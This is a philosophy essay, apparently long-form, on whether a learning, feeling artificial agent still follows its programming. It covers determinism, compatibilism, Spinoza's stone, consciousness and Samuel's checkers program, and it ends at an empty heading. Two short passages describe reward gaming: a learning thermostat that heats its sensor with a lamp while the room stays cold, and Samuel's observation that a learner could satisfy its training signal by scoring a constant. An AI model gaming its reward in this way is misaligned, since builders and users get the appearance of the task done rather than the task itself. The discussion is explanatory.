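# Whether a Sentient Artificial Agent Still Follows Its Programming, and What Complex Programming Has to Do with Free Will

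## The argument and its terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as a significant kind of control over one's own actions. Philosophers have argued for about two thousand years over what that control consists of and whether anyone has it. Much of the dispute concerns causes. If earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything a person does, it is unclear in what sense the person could have done anything else. Computers raise the same difficulty more plainly, because a computer's program seems to determine what the computer does.

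An artificial agent is a built system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, guided by what it represents as true. Suppose that such an agent could learn, and could also feel pleasure and pain. One line of argument is that it would still only be following its programming, and that people are no different. In steps:

1. A programmed system does only what its program, its stored state and its input together produce.
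2. In an artificial agent, learning and feeling would themselves come about in that way.
3. So an artificial agent that learns and feels still follows its programming.
4. The agent seems not to follow its programming only because the programming is too complex for anyone to read.
5. Human behaviour likewise comes from inherited and learned dispositions meeting a person's surroundings.
6. So human beings follow their programming too, and seem not to for the same reason.

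Premise 1 is a more careful version of the remark, which the mathematician Alan Turing discussed, that a machine can do only what people order it to do. John McCarthy (2000), a computer scientist writing about free will in robots, gave the idea an exact form. In his simplest model a machine obeys an equation of the type

a(t + 1) = A(a(t), s(t))

where a(t) is the machine's state at time t, s(t) is the signal that reaches it, and A is a fixed rule that turns the two into the next state. Learning fits inside this equation. A program that learns writes new values into its stored state, and the same rule A then works on the new values. Feeling is the harder half of premise 2, since nobody has shown that a program can produce feeling at all. But the premise is conditional: if a program did produce feeling, the feeling would be one more result of rule, state and signal.

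McCarthy's machines contain no random element. Many real programs draw random numbers, and when they do, the earlier state no longer determines the next one. Premise 1 still holds if the random number counts as an input, but then a system can satisfy the premise without being deterministic.

### Three senses of following a program

"Following its programming" can mean *executing the program* or *doing what the builder intended*, and a badly wired thermostat does only the first. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when it is warmer. Swapping two wires makes it do the reverse, so with the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 15, the heating stays off and the room gets colder. The thermostat is executing its program without error, because its circuit and sensor reading produce every step, but the builder wanted a warm room.

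Systems that learn require another sense of "following its programming." Suppose the manufacturer replaces the fixed circuit with one that tries out actions and strengthens whichever ones bring the sensor to 20 degrees. The device also controls a lamp beside the sensor, and it learns to warm the sensor by switching on the lamp. The sensor reads 20 degrees, but the room stays cold. The device is now *pursuing what training rewarded*, which is not what the manufacturer intended. It is also still executing its program, as it was throughout training.

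Steps 1 to 3 require only that "following its programming" mean executing the program. That makes the conclusion in step 3 very secure but rather uninformative, since a machine always executes its program unless the hardware breaks. When people say that a machine has gone beyond its programming, they usually mean that it has departed from its builder's intentions, and in that sense premise 4 looks wrong as it stands. An electrician could read the reversed thermostat's circuit in a minute and would find that its departure from its purpose is real, not an illusion. So complexity can at most explain why people overlook that a machine is executing its program.

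The builder's intentions have no clear counterpart in human beings, unless human beings have a builder. Reward in training roughly corresponds to the way upbringing reinforces habits. If following a program means executing it, the argument applies to people only if a person's dispositions and surroundings together determine each act. Few would dispute that these influence what people do, but influence is not enough to establish step 6.

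### Sentience, determinism and predictability

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A thermostat registers cold, but presumably nothing feels bad to it. Sentience differs from free will, at least on some accounts. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that a system could in principle have either experiences or the ability to choose and control its actions without having the other.

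Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix one future. A system is predictable if some observer could work out what it will do before it does it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made determinism and predictability easy to confuse by describing determinism through an imaginary intelligence that knows every force and position in the universe, and so sees the whole future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, later mathematics showed that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power for this. Even a modest forecast of a chaotic system can fail, because tiny differences in the system's starting state grow. A determined system may therefore be unpredictable to everyone in the world, and parts of an undetermined world may be very easy to predict. The same entry compares a determined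 person to a marionette that doesn't know about its strings, and adds that the strings would be just as alarming if nobody ever predicted the marionette's movements.

Whether determinism is true remains an open question. Quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will concludes that current science does not decisively support the idea that the past settles everything people do. But Premise 5 is more about biology and psychology than about physics. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry treats physical, psychological, biological and theological determinism as separate threats to free will, and a philosopher may accept one kind of determinism while denying another.

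### Two readings of the complexity premise

Premise 4 attributes the agent's apparent freedom to complexity. On one reading, complexity hides the programming from observers. On a stronger reading, complexity makes the agent free, because a sufficiently complex system stops merely following its program and starts to choose. People easily move from the first claim to the second, but the first does not entail the second.

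McCarthy's example of a chess program with three kinds of observer shows why. Superhuman Martians work out its next move by following the electronics. Someone with less computing power, who knows the program and the position, runs a copy on another computer and gets the same answer. A human chess player can rule out the obviously disastrous moves but can't tell which of the remaining moves, say two, the program will choose. The player is uncertain about the next move and the Martians are not, though the program and the position are the same, so the uncertainty is a fact about the observer. If being hard to predict made the program free, it would be free relative to the player and unfree relative to the Martians at the same move.

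The ambitious reading also faces the objection that simple systems may have some free will and that free choices may be easy to predict. McCarthy held that free will does not require a very complex system, because young children and rather simple programs can represent the thought "I can, but I won't" and act on it. List gives the example of his friends, who know that he dislikes alcohol and correctly predict that he will order something else, even though he still chooses the drink.

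List still gives complexity a smaller role. He doesn't attribute free will to a chess computer or a thermostat, because a mechanical description explains them just as well as talk of choice. He would be more willing to attribute choices to a system so complex that explaining it mechanically was practically infeasible. This is probably the best support for the ambitious reading, but it is limited. List treats the success of an explanation in terms of choice as evidence that a system chooses, and complexity matters because it makes the rival mechanical explanation impractical. A critic could still object that what is "practically infeasible" depends on who is doing the explaining, and the Martian example raises the same problem.

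### Three positions on free will

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Early compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, thought that freedom is the absence of obstruction, not of causation: a woman acts freely if she does what she wants, and would have done otherwise had she wanted otherwise. This test is too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will gives the example of Luke, whose agoraphobia makes it impossible for him even to choose to go outside, though it may still be true that he would go if he chose to. More recent compatibilists therefore add conditions. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process behind an action could respond to a good reason for acting differently, and Harry Frankfurt asks whether the agent identifies with the desire that moves her. None of them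 would object to a programmed agent merely because it has a program, but they would want to know what kind of process the program carries out.

McCarthy, a compatibilist about programs, worked out what "could have done otherwise" might mean for a deterministic machine. He imagines disconnecting the output wires of one component in a larger machine and replacing its signals with ones chosen by hand. The component *can* do whatever some sequence of those signals would bring about, regardless of what its own rule makes it send. In one of his examples, a component sends the number 2 at the first step, which moves a second component from state 0 to state 2, and the second component's state can never go down again. If the first component had sent a 1, the second would have gone to state 1. So the first component can put the second in state 1, but won't. A third component in the same machine cannot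 do so with any signal. This distinction between what a component can do and what it will do is exact, and it doesn't depend on any randomness in the machine.

Incompatibilists, who think that free will cannot exist if determinism is true, will answer that the wires were connected and only one signal could have come down them. Their best-known argument is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. He argues that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither is up to us, our acts are not up to us either. David Lewis replied that a determined person does not need the power to break a law. He thought it enough that she is able to do something she would have done only if a law had failed, provided that her act neither was nor caused the failure. Opponents doubt that this ability matters much, since it does not explain why Luke is unable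 to go outside.

Libertarianism, in the sense unrelated to politics, combines incompatibilism with the claim that people have free will. Some libertarians hold that a free choice needs no cause, others that the agent's reasons cause the choice without making it inevitable, and others that the agent herself, and not just events inside her, causes it. All of them would deny free will to an agent whose program and input fix every output. Adding a random number generator would remove the determinism but probably not their objection, because the number is no more the agent's own doing than the program was. Critics raise a similar objection to the libertarian account of human choice, that a choice not settled by anything beforehand looks like luck. Libertarians usually reply that the agent exercises control in the act of choosing, not before it. Those who think reasons can cause a free choice without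 making it inevitable could perhaps accept a machine built that way as free. It is much less clear what an engineer would have to build to satisfy those who require the agent herself to be the cause.

Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the free will that moral responsibility requires. PhilPapers' *Free Will Skepticism* describes two main routes to it. Hard determinists hold that determinism is true and rules out free will. More recent sceptics add that indeterminism would not help, because it makes action too much a matter of chance. Galen Strawson's argument does not depend on determinism. He argues that how people act depends on how they are mentally, so to be responsible for an act they would have to be responsible for being that way. They would then need to have chosen, for reasons, to be that way, and to be responsible for being moved by those reasons, and so on without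 end. A programmed agent would be in exactly this position, and rewriting its own code would only push the problem back one step. Alfred Mele answers that freedom belongs primarily to actions and only derivatively to character. Strawson (2011) grants in his encyclopedia article *Free will* that the experience of choice leaves many people with a conviction of absolute responsibility that no argument removes.

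Both the sceptic and the compatibilist can accept step 6, but the compatibilist will conclude that following a program in the executing sense does not stop anyone from being free. The comparison between people and machines cannot settle any question about freedom without a further premise about what freedom requires. Most libertarians will want to reject premise 5.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 59.2% of philosophers who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will, while 11.4% gave some other answer. The survey's results page, PhilPapers' *Free will*, shows that the share for compatibilism falls only to 57.7% when people who endorsed more than one view are excluded. In a narrower group of departments, chosen for comparison with an earlier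 survey, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey, and they came largely from English-language philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the majority view is a guide to the truth.

### What the eight cases test

Spinoza imagined a stone that is conscious of its flight and thinks it flies by choice. The example tests whether feeling changes what moves a thing. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved with practice, tests whether learning takes a machine beyond what its programmer put into it. Rule 30 is a very short recipe for colouring rows of squares, and its disorderly patterns test whether unpredictability has anything to do with freedom. With language models, premise 4 is taken literally, and the question is how much of a trained system's programming researchers can read.

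The digger wasp, an insect known for repeating a fixed routine, is a test case for how far the word "preprogrammed" applies to human behaviour. Benjamin Libet's experiment compared the timing of brain activity with the moment at which people reported deciding to move. The experiment tests whether conscious choice comes too late to matter. In the thought experiments about Ernie and Professor Plum, somebody else designs or manipulates each character to commit murder. These cases test whether a designer makes a determined agent any less free. Voyager, a software agent that plays the game Minecraft, is a test case for whether a program can already meet a compatibilist standard such as List's, which requires goal-directed agency, alternatives to choose from and control over the resulting action.

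## Spinoza's stone and what feeling adds

In 1674 the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza wrote to Georg Hermann Schuller, who had passed on an objection from Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus. Tschirnhaus thought that experience proves people free, and that nobody could honestly deny having the power to wish, or not to wish, to write. In reply, Spinoza imagined a stone that keeps moving after it has been pushed and becomes able to think as it moves. The stone knows that it is striving as hard as it can to keep going, but it is not aware of the push. Spinoza concluded that the stone would believe itself completely free and would think it kept moving only because it wanted to.

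Spinoza thought people make the same mistake. A baby believes it freely wants milk, and a drunk man believes he freely says things he will regret when sober. They know what they want but not what made them want it. He gives the same explanation in the *Ethics* (part 2, proposition 35, scholium). He also wrote in the letter that what is true of the stone is true of any individual thing, however complicated.

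Spinoza therefore reached something like step 6 of the argument, that human beings follow their programming too, without relying on complexity. Any bystander can see what moves the stone, but the stone can't, because it observes only its own striving and not the earlier causes. Premise 4 concerns outsiders who can't read a complicated program, whereas an agent could be wrong about itself even if its program were one line long.

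### A weathervane, a needle and a retort

Pierre Bayle changed the example in the early eighteenth century. He imagined a weathervane that always receives a desire to turn in a certain direction along with the movement itself, or slightly before it. Because the vane knows nothing about wind, it would be convinced that it turned itself to get what it wanted. Bayle's version is harder to dismiss than Spinoza's because the vane seems to have good evidence. Whenever it wants to face west, it soon does. But one outside cause produces both the desire and the movement, and the desire doesn't cause the movement.

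René Descartes cited a vivid inner feeling of independence as proof that people are free. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied in his *Theodicy* (1710, section 50) that this is as if a magnetic needle took pleasure in turning north and thought that it turned independently of any other cause, because it could not perceive the magnetic matter that moved it. The needle is the only one of these objects that is clearly sentient, since it enjoys turning. Spinoza gave his stone thought and striving, but he did not say that it enjoyed flying.

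Arthur Schopenhauer agreed with Spinoza about what the stone would believe, but added that the stone would be right. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818, volume 1, section 24), he argued that a push is to a stone what a motive is to a person, and that the stone's weight and rigidity are, in their inner nature, the same thing that a person knows from within as will. He also thought that a person's character and motives necessitate each act, so his stone is right that its own will moves it but would be wrong to think that it could have flown somewhere else. Few philosophers now accept that gravity is a kind of will, but Schopenhauer identified Spinoza's unargued assumption that the stone's wanting plays no part in moving it.

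### What the stone can establish

Spinoza's example combines three claims: feeling does not change the stone's path, the feeling of freedom is not evidence about causes, and that feeling comes from ignorance of causes.

Spinoza's stone shows that something could have a strong sense of moving itself even though its wanting made no difference. Bayle's vane strengthens this point, since even when wanting and moving match perfectly, the wanting may have no effect. The stone cannot support the claim that feeling never changes the path, because Spinoza added thought to a stone that was already moving and stipulated that its motion stayed the same.

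The claim about evidence does better. Let F be the feeling of having freely chosen, and D the hypothesis that earlier causes determined the choice. The feeling counts as evidence against D only if

P(F | not D) > P(F | D)

that is, only if people are more likely to have the feeling when their choices are undetermined than when they are determined. Leibniz's point is that the causes of a decision are often imperceptible. If so, a person would feel free whether or not they were there, the two probabilities would be equal, and the feeling would tell us nothing about D. It would not be evidence for determinism either. Spinoza needed a separate reason to think that outside causes determine everything people do, and in the letter he simply asserts it.

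One reply is that occasional errors don't discredit a whole kind of experience. In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues defend free will on the basis of a theory of consciousness. They discuss experiments in which psychologists convinced people that they had moved a hand of their own free will when the experimenter had moved it. They argue that these illusions arise under special conditions and do not show that ordinary decisions are illusory too. That seems right about whether a person's decision moved her hand, but it doesn't address what produced the decision, which is where Leibniz thought introspection fails.

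The third claim, that ignorance produces the feeling, is the weakest as stated. Most people don't know what makes them hiccup, yet nobody feels that they chose to. Spinoza's full explanation excludes hiccups because it requires awareness of a desire as well as ignorance of its causes. It also predicts that learning the causes should weaken the feeling, but the examples conflict on this. Tononi and colleagues imagine a computer that simulates someone's neurons and announces which charity she will choose before she chooses. They expect that she would feel like a puppet. List's friends can predict that he won't order alcohol, and he knows why as well as they do, yet he regards the order as his own choice. Perhaps the feeling survives when people learn that their own reasons moved them and fades when they learn of causes that seem unrelated to those reasons.

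The stone's feeling is also a poor match for the human one, because the stone never considers doing anything else. Tononi and colleagues describe a driver on a deserted highway who is conscious, in control of the car and absorbed in the radio. In their view, freedom comes into play only when she wonders whether to turn left for home or right for a snack. The stone is like the driver before she wonders. It wants to continue and does, so it may feel willing, but Spinoza's story gives it no experience of choosing between two courses.

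### Idle feelings and working feelings

The main objection to using the stone as a model for animals or machines is that the stone's feeling has no effects, while an animal's pain changes what it does. A dog that burns its nose on a stove pulls back and afterwards keeps away from the stove. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, because no pain makes them stop leaning on a hot surface or walking on a broken ankle. If pain were like the stone's thoughts, lacking it should make no difference to what anyone does.

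McCarthy's equation for a machine's next state makes the contrast exact. Divide the state into two parts, with f for the feeling and x for everything else, and let s again be the signal. If the feeling is idle, the equations are

x(t + 1) = X(x(t), s(t))

f(t + 1) = F(x(t), s(t))

The rest of the machine produces the feeling, but f appears nowhere in the rule for x. Delete it, and x goes through exactly the same states as before. If the feeling is a working part, then

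x(t + 1) = X(x(t), f(t), s(t))

and deleting f can change everything that follows.

Suppose a kitchen robot grips a hot pan and damages its fingers, and suppose, for illustration, that one quantity in its memory is its pain. In the idle design, the damage raises this quantity, but no other part of the program reads it, so the robot grips the pan the same way the next day. In the working design, a learning routine reads the quantity and lowers the value the robot assigns to gripping hot pans. The pain therefore changes what the robot does the next day, when it uses a cloth or leaves the pan alone.

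The feeling has not taken the robot outside its programming in the executing sense. Rules X and F together are McCarthy's single rule written in two lines, and the code, the stored state and the input still produce every step. The robot may well have stopped doing what its builder intended, if the builder wanted the pan moved. This is probably why feeling seems to liberate machines in stories, because the robot that minds being burnt disobeys, and disobedience looks like escape even though the feeling worked through the program.

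An epiphenomenalist, who thinks that feelings are by-products without any effects, will object that the nerve signal pulls the dog's nose away and the hurting merely accompanies it. Likewise, the robot's stored number would cause its response whether or not anything hurts. Those who think that pain is a certain process in the body can reply that the hurting has whatever effects that process has. The equations cannot settle this, because they describe what a state does, not whether being in it feels like anything. They do show that step 3 of the argument holds on either view. If feelings have no effects, they cannot change what the program produces, and if they are physical working parts, they are among the things by which the program produces it.

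The view that a feeling is something non-physical that acts on the machinery would threaten step 3. A robot with such a feeling would sometimes do things that its code, memory and input did not produce on their own. To an engineer, this would look like a hardware fault, even though the hardware passed every test. Premise 2 rules this out by assuming that feeling arises and operates through the program, so someone who believes that human minds act on human brains from outside has a reason to reject it.

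Whether feelings affect behavior also matters outside debates about machines. Wittenbols (2024) argues in a student thesis, *Phenomenally Conscious Philosophical Zombies*, that free will is undermined by epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effect on what we do. The title refers to the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If epiphenomenalism is true, real people differ from zombies only by having experiences that don't affect their behavior, much like Bayle's weathervane.

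### Whether free will needs consciousness

Feelings can change behaviour, but whether an agent without them could be free is a separate question. Nearly everyone agrees that consciousness is not enough to make an agent free. In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2023), Maier imagines a person whose every movement and thought comes from a hidden controller. She still sees yellow and feels pain, but she is a sentient marionette and chooses nothing. Maier also contrasts a rock rolling downhill with a dolphin picking one of several routes to the same place. Outside forces determine which of many possible paths the rock takes, whereas the dolphin determines its own route. Giving the rock experiences would not by itself enable it to determine its path.

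Tononi and colleagues nonetheless hold that consciousness is necessary, based on Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory says that a physical system is conscious if its parts affect one another as a single whole, in a way that can't be reduced to the workings of separate pieces. A quantity written φ measures this unity by how much would be lost if one divided the system where its parts are most weakly connected. They conclude that a conscious whole exists for itself, while a rock, a car or a computer exists only for the conscious beings who observe and use it. They add the principle that gives the essay its title, that only what exists can cause, and infer that only conscious beings are causes in the full sense. They describe a rock rolling into an empty car and crushing it as "dust causing dust."

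Their argument about computers rests on a small example. They compare a system of four logic gates, the elementary switches from which engineers build processors, with a simple 117-gate computer programmed to simulate it. The two behave the same way, but only the four gates form an integrated whole, with φ above zero. The computer as a whole has a φ of zero because it breaks up into registers, a clock and other parts that are hardly integrated with one another. These parts would look the same whatever the computer was simulating. Tononi and colleagues conclude that a conventional computer perfectly simulating a human brain would not be conscious, would not genuinely cause anything and could not be responsible for anything, however intelligently it behaved. They leave aside quantum computers and machines built to copy the physical layout of a brain.

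They do not object to programming as such. They accept that someone with a good enough model of a person's brain could predict her decisions over a few seconds, but think she could still be free. In their account, a choice is free if the person consciously considers alternatives, weighs reasons, decides and controls the resulting action. Their theory also implies that Spinoza's story is impossible as he told it, because consciousness depends on how a thing's parts act on one another, and nobody could add it to a stone without changing the stone in other ways.

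This argument depends on integrated information theory, which Tononi and colleagues say experiments have to establish. Someone who accepts the theory's account of consciousness might still not accept the conclusion about freedom. Tononi and colleagues allow people to say that the rock caused the crash, as long as they mean causation in a lesser sense. A critic can then grant that a computer causes things only in that lesser sense and ask why freedom should need more. If a machine weighs reasons and acts on them, and would have acted differently given different reasons, it isn't obvious what it lacks other than consciousness, and whether freedom requires consciousness is the point in dispute.

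List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. An observer can in principle establish from outside whether a system has the capacities List requires for free will, whereas a subject has experiences from the inside. A zombie would have all the capacities without any experience, while a passive "experience machine" would have experiences but be unable to act. He also thinks that free will and the feeling of free will could each occur without the other, so the stone's mistaken belief that it is free doesn't count against anyone's freedom.

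List himself identifies the weak point in his position. Some philosophers think that having beliefs and goals already requires consciousness, and if they are right, nothing could have the agency he describes without being conscious. He leaves this requirement out of his definition because he thinks theories should assume as little as possible. That is a sensible way to keep the questions separate, but it doesn't show that something could have these capacities without experience. The idea of a zombie doesn't settle the matter either, since philosophers disagree about whether it is coherent.

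*When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, 2020) proposes a different reason for requiring consciousness, which is that things must be able to matter to a free agent. For a choice to matter, it argues, the agent has to be able to suffer when the choice goes wrong and enjoy it when it goes well, and to feel emotions such as guilt and gratitude in dealings with other people. An unfeeling robot could rank its options and reason about them as well as anybody, but it wouldn't care how things turned out. On this view, free will requires sentience and not just consciousness of some kind, so a being that saw colours and heard sounds but never minded anything would still lack it.

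Daniel Dennett had already suggested the opposite in 1984. He imagined unconscious creatures that could evaluate themselves rationally and respond properly to reasons others gave them, and he asked whether freedom depends on anything more. His disagreement with Nahmias depends on what caring is. The kitchen robot's stored quantity makes it avoid burns, persist in avoiding them and learn from its failures. A machine could care without feeling if caring is a far richer pattern of this sort, but not if caring includes the suffering itself. I put more weight on the second view for guilt and love than for preferring one route to another, but neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

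### What people say about feeling robots

Nahmias and his co-authors also studied whether ordinary people connect freedom with feeling. They built on experiments in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (Shepherd, 2014), in which people were asked about robots that look, talk and act just like humans. In one story, a robot named Sal finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Most participants attributed free will to Sal if the story described the robots as conscious, and most did not if it described them as lacking consciousness, although Sal's behaviour was the same.

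Nahmias and colleagues ran two online studies with students at Georgia State University. In the first, with 324 usable participants, one group read about humanlike robots that learn from experience, another about robots preprogrammed with everything they needed, and a control group about human beings. All three groups read about the same behaviour, such as yelling after a car door slams on a hand or hesitating between two cereals, and then rated statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). People attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans, with average ratings for robots near the middle of the scale. Whether the robots learned or were preprogrammed made no detectable difference.

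The second study, with 278 usable participants, varied whether the robots learned and, separately, whether they were conscious. Some participants read that the robots really felt pain, saw colours and had emotions, while others read that the robots only appeared to. Participants rated the conscious robots higher on free will, but the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05). They did not rate the conscious robots higher on moral responsibility or the ability to reason. Learning again made no detectable difference.

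The researchers then looked for what linked consciousness to free will in people's answers. Describing the robots as conscious predicted higher free-will ratings, with a coefficient of 0.31. That coefficient fell to 0.003 once the analysis accounted for how far each participant thought the robots could feel emotions. Believing that the robots could feel emotions such as guilt and pride predicted free-will ratings best. Belief in simpler emotions such as fear and anger predicted them less strongly, and belief that the robots could experience sights, sounds and smells did not predict them. This pattern fits the proposal that freedom requires things to matter to the agent. It is weaker evidence than an experiment on emotion would provide, because the researchers varied consciousness but only measured beliefs about emotion. A participant who had already decided that a robot was free might have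 credited it with guilt for that reason.

Some participants in the second study read about robots whose conscious experiences had no effects, which came close to a direct test of Spinoza's stone. Their answers did not differ significantly from those about ordinary conscious robots, and the researchers left the condition out of the main analysis, noting that the idea was probably hard to convey. So we can't tell from the study whether people think a feeling that has no effects is enough for freedom. People who hear that a robot feels pain may assume that the pain has effects.

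Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, doubt that surveys of this kind are about feeling. They argue that in everyday speech "consciousness" mostly concerns being awake, aware and in control, all of which are obviously connected with free will. This is a strong objection to Shepherd's robot study, because he described the conscious robots as consciously deliberating as well as feeling pain. It is even stronger against another of his experiments, in which a man named Jim punches someone standing either where Jim can consciously see him or in a part of the visual field Jim is unaware of. "Conscious" there means little more than knowing who is there. The objection is weaker against Nahmias and colleagues, who told participants specifically about pain, colours and emotions, but participants could still have taken the unfeeling robots to be less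 aware of what they were doing.

Later surveys are broadly consistent with people's reluctance to call machines free. Astobiza (2024) asked whether people attribute minds and free will to machines, and List summarises the answer as broadly negative. People are sometimes more willing to attribute consciousness to machines. Scott (2023) surveyed 100 people and found that many saw a degree of it in the language model GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner.

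These results are evidence about the concept of free will that people use, and philosophers who claim to analyse that concept have to take them into account. However, Nahmias and colleagues surveyed only students at one American university, whose average age was about twenty. None of the results can show whether a robot would be free or would feel anything. Participants read that the robots were conscious, but nobody knows whether a real machine is conscious. Shepherd himself says that popular opinion does not decide which theory of free will is true, since good arguments can overturn a widely shared intuition.

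## Samuel's checkers program and what learning adds

The students whom Nahmias and colleagues surveyed attributed no more free will to robots that learn than to preprogrammed ones. People who build computers have often expected learning to matter more, because a machine that learns can gain abilities that nobody wrote into it. They were answering a claim that Ada Lovelace published in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

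### Turing on orders and teaching

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC radio talk, Turing pointed out that Lovelace had described what the engine can do, and that readers are tempted to add the word "only". He accepted that a machine can do only what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he denied that it can do only what people *know how* to order. A programmer can give orders without knowing what will come of them, just as someone can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

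Turing therefore accepted premise 1 but disagreed with Lovelace's followers about what programmers know. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had already blamed the belief that machines cannot surprise us on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

In the same article, Turing proposed writing a program like a child's mind, simpler than one that thinks like an adult, and educating it partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely. Turing noted that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

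Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Presumably he meant that ordinary laws change while the procedure for making them stays the same. In McCarthy's equation, the fixed rule A corresponds to the constitution, and the stored state holds the ordinary laws.

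### How Samuel's program learned

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952 and, by 1955, a version that learned. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) explains how the learning version worked. Samuel chose checkers because its simple rules let him concentrate on learning, and because no known procedure guaranteed at least a draw. He estimated that a computer examining three billion choices a second would need about 10²¹ centuries to explore every possible path through the game.

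The program instead looked a few moves ahead. It listed its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own next moves, and went further if a capture was pending. It scored the positions at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would choose the lowest score and the program the highest. Suppose one move leads to a score of 9 or −4, depending on the reply, and another leads to 3 or 2. The program picks the second move, because a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply that leads to −4.

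The scores came from a formula, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

score = c₀ × (piece advantage) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₆x₁₆

Each x compares the two sides on some feature of the position, such as how freely their pieces can move, and each coefficient c sets how much that feature counts. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features besides piece advantage. The program selected which 16 to use at any time and learned how heavily each should count and whether it was good or bad.

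It could not learn this by comparing its scores with the correct ones, because nobody knew the correct ones. Samuel relied on the fact that a rough scoring formula does less harm the further ahead a player looks. At each turn the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the score that looking ahead now gave. He called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so the features that had raised it probably deserved more weight. For each feature, the program kept a running figure C that recorded how well the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta:

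new C = old C + (±1 − old C) / N

The program used +1 if the signs matched and −1 if they did not. N started at 16 and rose in stages to 256, so each move counted for less as experience accumulated.

The numbers in the following example are invented, and it uses only two features besides the pieces, which are level. Mobility has a running figure of 0.30 and a coefficient of 8. Control of the centre has a running figure of 0.14 and a coefficient of 2. The program is 3 points ahead on mobility and 1 point behind on the centre, so it scores the position at 3 × 8 − 1 × 2 = 22. At its next turn, looking ahead gives a score of only 10, and delta is −12. Mobility had pushed the score up, which doesn't match a negative delta, while the centre had pushed it down, which does:

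mobility: 0.30 + (−1 − 0.30) / 16 ≈ 0.22

centre: 0.14 + (1 − 0.14) / 16 ≈ 0.19

The program then gave the feature with the largest running figure a fixed maximum coefficient, here 8, and set the others by comparison with it. If the largest figure was between two and three times another feature's, its coefficient was four times as large. If it was less than twice the other's, its coefficient was twice as large. Mobility's figure was a little over twice the centre's before the update and is now only slightly larger, so the centre's coefficient rises from 2 to 4. The program would now score the earlier position at 20, a little closer to 10.

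For practice, the program played against a copy of itself. Alpha adjusted the coefficients in its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. Samuel treated three losses by Alpha as a sign that its adjustments weren't working, so the program then set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero to push it towards a different way of playing.

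Samuel fixed the coefficient for piece advantage himself, so Alpha could not adjust it. He described it as, in effect, one of the instructions defining the machine's task. Reversing its sign would have made the program play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would then only have made it better at losing them. Fixing the coefficient also kept the program from meeting its training goal without learning anything about checkers. The learning procedure rewarded scores that agreed with later scores, and Samuel noticed that a program could achieve perfect agreement by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

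### How well it played

Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. The program's progress was uneven. In the first 28 test games with adjustable coefficients, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and at least 20 different features had the top coefficient at some point. Fairly good amateurs who played it partway through found it tricky but beatable. This version had still not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one. After Samuel made the learning more stable, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6.

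A more famous result came in 1962, when the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". Jonathan Schaeffer, who later developed the checkers program Chinook, found that Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966 and that his tournament results never justified calling him a master. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes these findings from Schaeffer's book. According to Chinook's analysis, the game was level until Nealey gave up the last piece guarding his back row. Samuel's program later made a serious mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed it. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players contesting the world championship. Samuel acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using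 the Game of Checkers. II* that the program still could not outplay masters.

The Nealey game is therefore poor evidence that the program played at master level. But the program didn't have to beat a champion to count against Lovelace's claim. It came to play better than Samuel, who could not have written down how to play that well because he did not know.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

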